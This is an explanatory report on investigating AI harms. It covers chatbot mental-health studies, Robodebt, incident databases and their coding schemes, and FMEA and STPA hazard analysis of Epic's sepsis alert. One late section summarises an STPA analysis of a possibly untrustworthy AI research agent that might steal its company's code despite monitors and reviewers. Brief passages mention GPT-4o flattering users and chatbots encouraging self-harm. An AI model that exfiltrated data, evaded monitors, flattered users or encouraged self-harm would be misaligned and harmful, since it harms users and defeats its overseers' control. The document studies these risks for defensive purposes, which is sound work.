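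Experiments help, but they are still too small to detect rare harms. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot. At the rate above, the researchers would have expected about 0.02 first psychotic episodes among the participants, so the study could not have detected an effect on psychosis.

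A company could run a more convincing study when it releases a safeguard that it expects to help. It could give the safeguard to a random half of consenting users first and compare their later medical records with the other half's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25 to 20 episodes per 100,000 people a year, the study would need about 1.4 million people in each group. Companies have enough users for this, but few would want to share their medical records, and outsiders would need to control the analysis. The study would also measure only the safeguard's effect, which could be small even if chat assistants do considerable harm.

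Researchers could compare each patient's use of a chat assistant in the weeks before a crisis with the same patient's use a few months earlier. This removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as a long-standing diagnosis. However, the illness may be causing the heavier use, because someone who is becoming ill may sleep less and chat more. Full transcripts and medical notes could show which change came first, and whether symptoms eased when the patient stopped using the assistant and came back when they resumed.

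### Generalising from one case

The usual objection to case studies, that nobody can generalise from a single case, is correct about rates. Investigators cannot tell from Robodebt what share of automated benefit systems harm people. To find out, they would have to count many incidents, as well as many systems that had none.

One case can still refute a claim of safety if the claim is strong enough. Robodebt, for example, refutes the claim that a right of appeal always protects people from lasting damage by automated errors, though not the claim that it usually does. People did appeal, and the tribunal overturned debts, but the department corrected those cases and carried on. The royal commission concluded that individual appeals could have no noticeable effect on a failure of this size. Similarly, if a company with 800 million users says that its chat assistant seriously harms fewer than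 one user in a million, 50 proven cases would not contradict the claim, because it allows for almost 800.

A case can also reveal a mechanism that investigators can look for elsewhere. In Robodebt, officials replaced the income figure the law required with an average that was easier to get, treated recipients' failure to reply as evidence of debt, and corrected individual errors without asking how many others there were. Another agency could check its own software for these problems before anyone complains. The Dutch scandal did not involve income averaging, but there too the government made recipients responsible for errors in a complicated system, which suggests that this part of the mechanism is not unique to Australia. But both cases attracted inquiries because they went so badly, so a useful next case would be an agency that automated its decisions in much the same way and did little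 harm.

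## Comparing many incidents to find recurring causes

A single investigation can't show whether the cause it finds also occurs elsewhere. Public collections of incidents are now large enough to be worth searching for recurring causes, but counting incidents gives equal weight to very unequal events. The AI Incident Database, for example, has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had tens of thousands of victims, and one for a report of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which was a near miss.

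### What the public collections contain

People submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review them. Each record has a title, a description, the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and the reports of the incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found between one and 58 reports per incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit incidents they happen to read about.

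The AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies", also takes public submissions and reviews them by hand.

The OECD's monitor is mostly automated. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then summarize each event they keep and fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. The system adds new articles to an event for four days. After that, an article about the same event is likely to become a separate entry, which is a problem because lawsuits and longer analyses often appear months later.

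In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. They searched both for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two records, one of which was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

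### Coding one incident three ways

Researchers compare causes across incidents by reading each record and assigning it codes from a list. Three coding schemes are in common use. Their differences show in a familiar kind of incident, in which a lawyer asks a chatbot for supporting cases and then files a brief citing court decisions the chatbot invented.

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) codes each AI incident by the system's goals, methods and technical failures. Annotators start with the goal, which press reports nearly always reveal. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal to help infer the method, and use the goal and method to infer the failure. They label each code "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if it is only fairly likely, and link it to the passage that supports it. In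 the first 41 incidents, 51% of the codes were "potential".

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) distinguishes six mechanisms. Intentional harm comes from systems designed to harm, misuse of other systems, or attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm comes from AI failures, failures of human oversight, or the harmful side effects of using a system in a particular setting ("integration harm").

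The causal scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository is the simplest. Coders record whether a human, an AI or something else caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether the cause arose before or after deployment.

| Scheme | Plausible codes for the invented citations | What they bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, methods and failures | Goal: answering questions (known). Method: language model (known). Failures: invented facts (known), gaps in the training data (potential) | Other systems that might fail in the same way |
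| CSET | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Both the false answer and the lawyer's failure to check it |
| MIT | AI, unintentional, after deployment | A quick separation from deliberate misuse |

The first scheme covers only technical causes, so it cannot record the lawyer's failure to check the citations. Under MIT's scheme, coders might reasonably disagree about whether the AI or the human was responsible, since the chatbot invented the cases but the lawyer filed them. None of the three schemes has a code for why the lawyer did not check. The firm may have had no rule about checking citations, or the lawyer may have thought the chatbot was a search engine. An investigator using CAST would look for these causes, but anyone who counts only the codes will miss them.

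Pittaras and McGregor use earlier incidents to infer the causes of new ones, which is sensible for a single case but risky for counting how often a cause recurs. If an annotator infers that one translation system had biased training data because another did, a later count will include the same evidence twice. Researchers can avoid most of this double counting by including only causes coded as "known", but they would lose about half the data.

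### Agreement between coders

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is as useful for these schemes as for HFACS. If two coders agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 62% by chance, their kappa is about 0.47.

Few people have published figures on how well coders agree about AI incidents, and most of those figures are not about causes. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently coded 10 incidents. Their kappa, weighted to give credit for near agreement, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Mengesha and colleagues had people judge whether incidents matched a precise description, such as an injury involving a self-driving car, and got average kappas of 0.56 and 0.68 for two descriptions. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident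 Database*, report that CSET's repeated revisions to an earlier scheme for coding harm reduced but did not eliminate the variation between annotators.

Incidents can have different causes even when every coder gives them the same code. Paeth and colleagues describe two incidents involving self-driving features. One car braked unexpectedly on a highway, and another misread a stop sign. Any two coders would probably call both "AI failures", but the first car may need better judgement about when to brake and the second better recognition of signs. Reports often lack the technical detail to separate such cases, so editors and official investigators group them together. Labels can also fail to match the facts. The record that Paeth and colleagues cite for the stop sign incident has a title about Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow light.

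### What the cross-case studies found

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of generative AI incidents. The researchers combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of them practised coding together on a random tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They could assign several causes to each incident.

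Most of the incidents harmed people or companies that were not using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic video or a company that paid a fraudster who used a cloned voice. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, and invented facts contributed to 56. Li and colleagues coded the invented court citations as both "hallucination" and "improper use", and considered both necessary for the harm.

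Only nine incidents had a known cause related to how a developer released its system, such as failing to explain a model's limits. That count is almost certainly too low, because outsiders rarely learn how a company decided to release something. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, the causes became public mainly because OpenAI described them.

Li and colleagues contrast their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues, who studied 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because generative AI makes it easy to impersonate people. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to code their incidents, while Li and colleagues coded theirs by hand, so some of the difference may come from the method. Coding the same incidents both ways would show how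 much.

Where a report did not say whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. For example, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was. Their results are therefore a better guide to how things can go wrong than to how much harm people suffered.

To study accountability for AI incidents, Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, then studied in depth the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a public response. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, even though it was clear who was responsible. Deepfakes by unknown people led to the strongest demand for new laws. The researchers also found tentative evidence that organisations got more substantial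 responses than individual users did.

The most important number for studying causes is the 48 incidents, only 5% of the total, that have a recorded company response, because the company's account is often the only source on what happened inside a system. Editors may have missed some responses, but for most incidents coders have to work from what outsiders could see.

Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then checked them against another 200 chosen at random. One conclusion is that different mechanisms need different remedies. Better security, for example, does nothing about integration harm. The conclusion seems right and doesn't depend on how common each mechanism is.

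Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly correlated with how capable a model is, because many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. Robodebt shows that a simple system can do great harm. But there are many more simple systems than advanced ones, and they have been in use for longer, so they could account for many incidents even if each was fairly safe. Measuring the correlation would require data on harm per use, which the database cannot provide. Hoffmann's report also predates the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, which weaker models probably couldn't have carried out.

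### What a 55% rise could mean

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Both collections show incidents rising, but they draw on much of the same news, so the second is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The number of recorded incidents equals the number of uses times the average number of harms per use times the share of harms that reach the database. A 55% rise in any one of these would raise recorded incidents by 55% if the other two stayed constant. If use tripled and harms per use halved, with the same share reaching the database, recorded incidents would rise by 50% even though each use had become safer.

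The share of harms that reach a database could easily change by this much. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database: somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells a person who reports it, then the database picks up the report and the event fits its definition. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all cases pass each step. Of 10,000 harms, about 156 would reach the database. If journalists became more interested in AI and the rate at one step rose from 50% to 77.5%, about 242 would reach it, a rise of 55% with no change in the harm.

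A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user passes these steps easily, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may fail several. Hoffmann notes that the database also leaves out harms that don't occur as separate events, such as students learning less because they rely on AI.

Surveys offer a partial check because they have different biases. In one that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Heavier use by the same organisations could explain this rise, but so could more dangerous systems or better detection.

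Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where the amount of use can be reasonably measured. Mengesha and colleagues found that reports to the US road safety agency of crashes involving automated driving rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 reported crashes per million miles to 5.4, even though the number of reports nearly doubled.

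The second distance is a rough estimate. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of miles, 49% and 68%. The higher estimate is Waymo's share of crash reports, which is a questionable proxy for its share of miles. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5, so the rate still falls in both cases.

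Chatbots have no standard measure of use comparable to mileage for cars. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's published figures to all chatbots and estimated that American conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a harmful reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of harmful replies would therefore have fallen from 60% to about 33%, even as the number of conversations containing one grew. After allowing for their own rough estimate of the uncertainty, they put the probability that use rose and the rate fell at only 59%.

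### Having language models infer the causes

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow. *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) demonstrated how a language model could read incident reports and suggest possible causes, an approach Sidhu and colleagues describe as a form of fault-tree analysis. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described using a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database under MIT's schemes. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* says the university's tracker now covers 1,600 incidents.

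The demonstration involved a harder task than most of the later work because it required suggesting a chain of causes for an incident. The published tests measure only the easier task of choosing between "human" and "AI".

In its June 2026 test, MIT compared eight models with the two experts, who discussed their disagreements and settled on a final answer for each of the 10 incidents. On the causal scheme, all eight models' answers matched the final answers more often than the experts' answers had matched each other before the discussion.

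This comparison favors the models. Suppose the two experts agree on 80 of 100 ratings and settle the other 20 by discussion, with each expert's rating chosen half the time. Each expert then matches 90 of the final ratings. A model that matches 85 would score above the experts' 80% agreement with each other but below either expert's 90% agreement with the final ratings.

The models did badly on the EU's risk levels, where four of the eight scored below chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level. But they tested the new instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to write them, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. They plan to set some incidents aside for later checks.

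Mengesha and colleagues tested how well an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, could judge whether incidents matched their two descriptions. Its average kappa with the human coders was 0.69 for self-driving injuries and 0.81 for chatbots, higher than the human coders' agreement with one another. But despite the high average for self-driving cars, it agreed with the human coders much less than they agreed with one another on whether the specified harm had occurred (0.51, against 0.80). Newer models would probably do better.

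But a better model can't recover facts that the reports leave out. Ezell and colleagues point out that public data on agents lack things an investigator needs, such as the chain of thought and browser history. MIT's experts worked from the same press reports as the models and were told to ignore anything else they knew. If the press had the cause wrong, a model could agree with the experts every time and still be wrong. Early analyses of the Tempe crash shared a mistake about the street lighting for this reason.

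A more useful test would be to give a model only the first week's press coverage of incidents that were later fully investigated, then compare the causes it identifies with the investigators' findings. The incidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data, which might otherwise include those findings. Few cases are suitable so far, but the growing number of detailed inquiries should make this test possible.

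### When a pattern is worth acting on

A high count is a good reason to investigate a group of incidents more closely. Suppose 200 incidents share a code. Investigators could choose 20 at random and study each properly. If 15 had the same mechanism, then probably between about 50% and 90% of all 200 would too, and a common fix would make sense. If only three did, the code would be grouping different problems together, as with the two cars.

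A safeguard that takes little money or time needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose incidents elsewhere suggest a 30% chance that a company's own system has a flaw that would cause $200,000 of harm a year. A check that prevents half of that harm would save an expected $30,000 a year (0.3 × 0.5 × $200,000). If the check costs $20,000 a year, the company should add it even though its system probably doesn't have the flaw. The decision is even easier for invented court citations, because court records show how the harm happens and a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. A law firm doesn't need to know how common invented citations are before it requires this check.

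Withdrawing a product or restricting a whole class of systems has much greater downsides, so it matters a great deal that the number of uses is unknown. Reported crashes of self-driving cars nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but crashes per mile fell. A regulator who banned the cars because of the higher total would be ignoring that fall, as well as the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same journeys.

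## Analysing hazards before deployment

Before a design is used, engineers can list the ways it could hurt someone and work out what would have to go wrong first. In **failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)**, they do this one part or step at a time and rank the possible failures. **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, the forward-looking counterpart of CAST, starts from the control structure and covers instructions that could be unsafe even when every part works.

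A hospital alert for sepsis is a good system to try both methods on, because outside researchers have measured how well it works. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk from their electronic record. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

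### FMEA, one failure at a time

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, including on the space shuttle and nuclear power plants. Rismani and colleagues describe seven steps:

1. List everything the system has to do, or every step of the process.
2. For each item, list the ways it could fail. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
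4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur from 1 to 10.
5. Identify whatever would reveal the failure, and score how hard it is to detect from 1 (almost certain to be noticed) to 10 (almost impossible to notice).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a **risk priority number**.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale in reverse, with 10 for the failures that are easiest to detect. This must be a mistake, because obvious failures would then get higher priority than hidden ones.

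Here is a short FMEA of the sepsis alert, with made-up scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

| What the system has to do | How it could fail | Effect | Possible cause | S | O | D | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which past patients had sepsis | It learns from wrong labels | Scores partly reflect billing habits | Hospitals bill for sepsis differently | 7 | 7 | 8 | 392 |
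| Raise the score before staff suspect sepsis | The score rises only after they order treatment | The alert adds nothing | Antibiotic orders are among the inputs | 8 | 6 | 8 | 384 |
| Alert staff to a patient with sepsis | No alert | Treatment starts late | Threshold too high | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Work at a new hospital | Accuracy falls | More missed cases and false alarms | Patients differ from those in the training data | 8 | 6 | 6 | 288 |
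| Stay quiet about other patients | False alarm | Staff lose time | Threshold too low | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |

False alarms rank last because each one does little harm and staff notice it quickly. But staff who get many false alarms start to ignore the alert and may then ignore a correct one. An FMEA has no column for how one failure makes another worse, so the analyst has to think of this unprompted.

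A more basic problem is that a deadly failure can get the same priority number as a much milder one. Scores of 9, 3 and 4 multiply to 108, and so do scores of 6, 6 and 3. The first failure might be a rare fault that kills patients, and the second a common one that keeps them in hospital for an extra day. Most people would want to prevent the deaths first.

Multiplying the scores also treats them as measurements, when they are only rankings. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not measurably twice as bad. For the failure scored 9, 3 and 4, one more point of occurrence adds 36 to the priority number, while one more point of severity adds only 12. The priority number therefore depends heavily on how often the analyst expects the failure to occur, which is often the hardest thing to judge about a new AI system. One practitioner told Rismani and colleagues that with some concerns "you don't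 know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A sensible precaution is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and use the priority number only to order the rest.

### STPA and the four ways to be unsafe

STPA has four steps, and none involves estimating probabilities:

1. Decide which losses are unacceptable, which hazards could lead to them, and where the system's boundary lies.
2. Draw the control structure.
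3. For each control action, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might happen, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

For the sepsis alert, the main loss is a death or injury that earlier treatment would have prevented. The hazard is a patient with untreated sepsis. Reversing the hazard gives the safety rule that the hospital must start treating sepsis promptly.

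The control structure has at least four controllers. Epic designs the model, a hospital committee sets the threshold, the software sends alerts to clinicians, and the clinicians order tests and treatment. The patient's record provides feedback to the clinicians and the software.

In the third step, analysts check each control action against four possibilities. For the action "alert the clinician", they might write:

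| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A patient develops sepsis, but the score never reaches the threshold |
| Wrongly given | The alert goes off for a patient without sepsis, who gets unnecessary antibiotics while another patient waits |
| Badly timed | The alert comes after the clinician has already ordered antibiotics |
| Wrong duration | Alerts keep repeating after staff have examined the patient, or staff silence them for so long that they miss a later deterioration |

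The control structure is most useful in the fourth step. Suppose an analyst wants to know why an alert might come too late. One possibility is that a clinician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the software reads the order in the record and raises the score, and the clinician then gets an alert about something they already suspected. This sequence is a closed loop on the diagram, and tracing it gives the analyst a reason to ask how much the score adds to what the clinician already knows.

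The same step covers the false alarms that the FMEA ranked last. A clinician who has seen ten wrong alerts may believe the eleventh is wrong too, and so ignore a correct one. The analyst would also notice that feedback is missing, because neither the hospital nor Epic learns which patients the alert missed unless somebody checks.

### Comparing the predictions with the 2021 validation

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation of the alert. They studied 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The alert went off in 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. The alert identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one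 for every 38 patients with an alert.

The Michigan researchers also measured the model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told University of Michigan IHPI that the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had it, and treated the time a clinician intervened as the time of onset. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

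| What researchers found | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The alert missed two thirds of cases | Listed as "no alert" | Listed as "not given" |
| Most alerts were false | Listed, but ranked last | Listed, along with the effect on later alerts |
| Billing codes made poor labels | Listed, if the analyst includes training data | Listed, if the analyst includes Epic's decisions |
| The model followed clinicians' own actions | Easy to miss unless the analyst checks when each input becomes available | Visible as a loop in the diagram |
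| The AUROC was 0.63 | No | No |

STPA does slightly better here, mainly because of the loop. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much that loop mattered, using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included all predictions up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. At that stage about 5% of the patients with a high score had sepsis, no better than picking patients at random, since 4.9% of all hospitalizations involved sepsis. The model also had less information that early in a stay, which may explain part of the fall.

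Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's response to the 2021 study, which was that a higher threshold would have been appropriate for doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold does reduce false positives, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases. It wouldn't have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

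Both analyses benefit from hindsight, so the comparison greatly overstates their value. Anyone who writes an FMEA of this alert today knows to include antibiotic orders. An FMEA written in 2018 might have had 60 rows, many about problems that never happened, and nobody can say whether the important ones would have stood out. A fair test would give the original product documents to analysts who had never heard of the alert, and would count their false leads as well as their successes.

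A hospital could have used either method to decide what to measure, though not to predict how badly the alert would perform. It could then have run the software silently for a month, with no alerts reaching staff, and compared the scores with what happened to the patients. Two weeks would have been enough at Michigan, which had about 1,500 hospitalizations in that time, about 100 of them with sepsis. If the alert missed 67 of those 100 cases, the true share of cases missed would probably lie between 58% and 76%, which is precise enough to show that something was wrong.

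In the medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, auditors map how a clinical AI system could fail and what the consequences would be, as in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They then test for those failures by examining errors, comparing groups of patients and trying difficult inputs. An audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays found more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, a weakness that the software's very high overall accuracy would have hidden.

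### What Epic changed

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites later external evaluations of the first version of the Epic sepsis model, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of this variation came from differences between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

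Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, citing company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before using it. Epic was also adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relying less on antibiotic orders. These changes address most of the causes near the top of the FMEA above.

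The new version predicts sepsis better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Depending on the site, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted.

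Several of the original hazards remain, though:

- **False alarms.** Staff would have to deal with roughly 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.
- **Missing alerts.** The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that window, and the researchers had to exclude them. A threshold that catches 60% of the other cases therefore catches at most about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7).
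- **Thresholds that don't transfer.** The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

All four health systems had trained the model on their own data, so the results may not apply to hospitals that skip this step. The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have prompted clinicians to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate, although the overall rate of sepsis did not change. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

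In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Trying the methods on other AI systems

Few people who assess AI systems have training in either method. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained each method for about five minutes and then discussed it for ten. They used a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA.

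The practitioners liked the structure, since many of them relied on brainstorming and methods that varied from project to project. FMEA resembled what some of them already did. STPA was less familiar, and they expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. Several doubted that their companies would make time for either. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Martelaro and colleagues had concluded from an earlier, smaller study with eight practitioners that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both studies collected opinions, and the people in the larger one had known about the methods for only a few minutes.

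In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then tried both methods on a text-to-image product. To learn how people build and use such products, they held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released them. They applied each method separately to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other models in a product, and an artist's use of the result. The six analyses took the lead researcher 60 to 72 hours in total, or 10 to 12 hours each, not counting the workshops and interviews.

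The researchers found social and ethical problems as well as technical ones, although neither method was designed to find social and ethical problems and the researchers had little information about the model. That is encouraging for companies that build products on other companies' models. But the trial only illustrated the methods and was not a full analysis. The same person also led both the FMEA and the STPA at each stage, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. This makes the trial weak evidence about which method finds more problems.

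There is some evidence from outside AI that the choice of method matters less than advocates suggest. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. The sepsis example suggests that the methods differ when problems arise from how people and software respond to each other, but one example chosen with hindsight is weak evidence. A better trial would randomly assign separate teams to the two methods, give them equal time, and compare the hazards they listed with the problems that later appeared.

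### PHASE

Applying STPA to AI raises questions that the STPA handbook doesn't settle, such as whether a model is a controller or the thing being controlled. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) worked through these questions in three cases and turned the answers into a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The three cases used different kinds of model. One was a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns of sepsis in premature babies. Another was a system in Canada that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin without a human approving each dose. The third generated images for storyboards. The researchers drew three control diagrams for each case.

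PHASE changes each of STPA's four steps:

| Step | What PHASE adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and boundaries | Social harms and poor performance count as losses, and the boundary goes around how people develop and use the model | Loss of privacy for the babies, loss of creativity for artists |
| Control structure | A component can change roles | The sepsis warning advises doctors, but controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it |
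| Unsafe control actions | Bad design choices, misuse and poor communication count alongside malfunctions | The data team picks the wrong clinical measurements |
| Causes | The model's abilities or uses may change after the analysis | A company retrains an image model, and its old safeguards no longer suffice |

The second row also applies to Epic's alert. If a hospital requires nurses to respond to every alert, false alarms will take up their time even if the nurses doubt them. An analyst who assumed that the software only gives advice would miss this problem. If nurses may ignore alerts, the greater danger is that they ignore a correct one.

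An audit of the model alone would miss the problem in the third row. The warning system for babies could pass every accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstands an alert. The researchers trace the possible causes to the data, the model or the doctor, which also shows who could fix each one.

The three cases are limited evidence that the method works. The lead researcher did the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and students on a graduate course tried out the guideline. Nobody has yet compared the listed hazards with what happened when people used the systems. The depth of information also varied. For the insulin system, the researcher met two specialists every month for eight months, but for the sepsis system she relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper.

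### STPA for an AI company's own agents

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a more advanced system, an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and has access to its confidential code. The company cannot be sure the agent is trustworthy, so it surrounds the agent with monitors, human reviewers and other safeguards. The loss to prevent is the agent stealing the code.

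Other researchers had sketched a **safety case** for this setup, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius wanted to know whether STPA would reveal anything that the sketch had not made explicit. He drew the control structure, listed 18 hazards, and, for one of them, identified four unsafe control actions and a possible cause of each.

The additional causes were mostly about people and organisations. Staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when managers want a project finished. Human reviewers might be less reliable than assumed in the argument. A safeguard might fail unnoticed because nobody checks it. A test of the agent's abilities would not reveal any of these causes. The lack of authority closely resembles what happened in Robodebt, where people who saw problems could not stop the programme.

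The comparison is a little unfair to the safety case, which its writers never meant to be complete. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The company in the analysis was hypothetical, so the causes are plausible, but nobody knows how likely they are. Mylius recommends that a developer try the method on a real system, with one or two people tracking how long it takes and whether they find anything new.

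### Problems nobody thinks of

Analysts can list only the failures they can imagine. STPA's four questions help by making them consider cases they would otherwise skip, such as an alert that goes on for too long. But the analysts still have to include the right controllers in the diagram.

Lists of past failures help too. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* names four kinds of failure in clinical AI that are common enough to expect: badly chosen labels, poor results at new sites, decline after deployment, and the ways people respond to the system. The first two were the main problems with Epic's first version. A team that started its FMEA from this list would have to consider these problems, even if none of its members had thought of them.

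Two analysts working separately can estimate roughly how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, so if the two worked independently, 15 is probably about half of the total. That suggests about 30 hazards, of which the two have found 25. The real number is likely to be higher, because people with similar training overlook the same things. Analysts with different backgrounds, such as a nurse and a software engineer, are therefore a better choice.

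### Models with no fixed purpose

FMEA begins with a list of functions, and a general-purpose language model doesn't have one. People use the same model to write code, plan meals and discuss a divorce. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that the functions of a large model are spread through it with no clear boundaries, so nobody can examine them one at a time.

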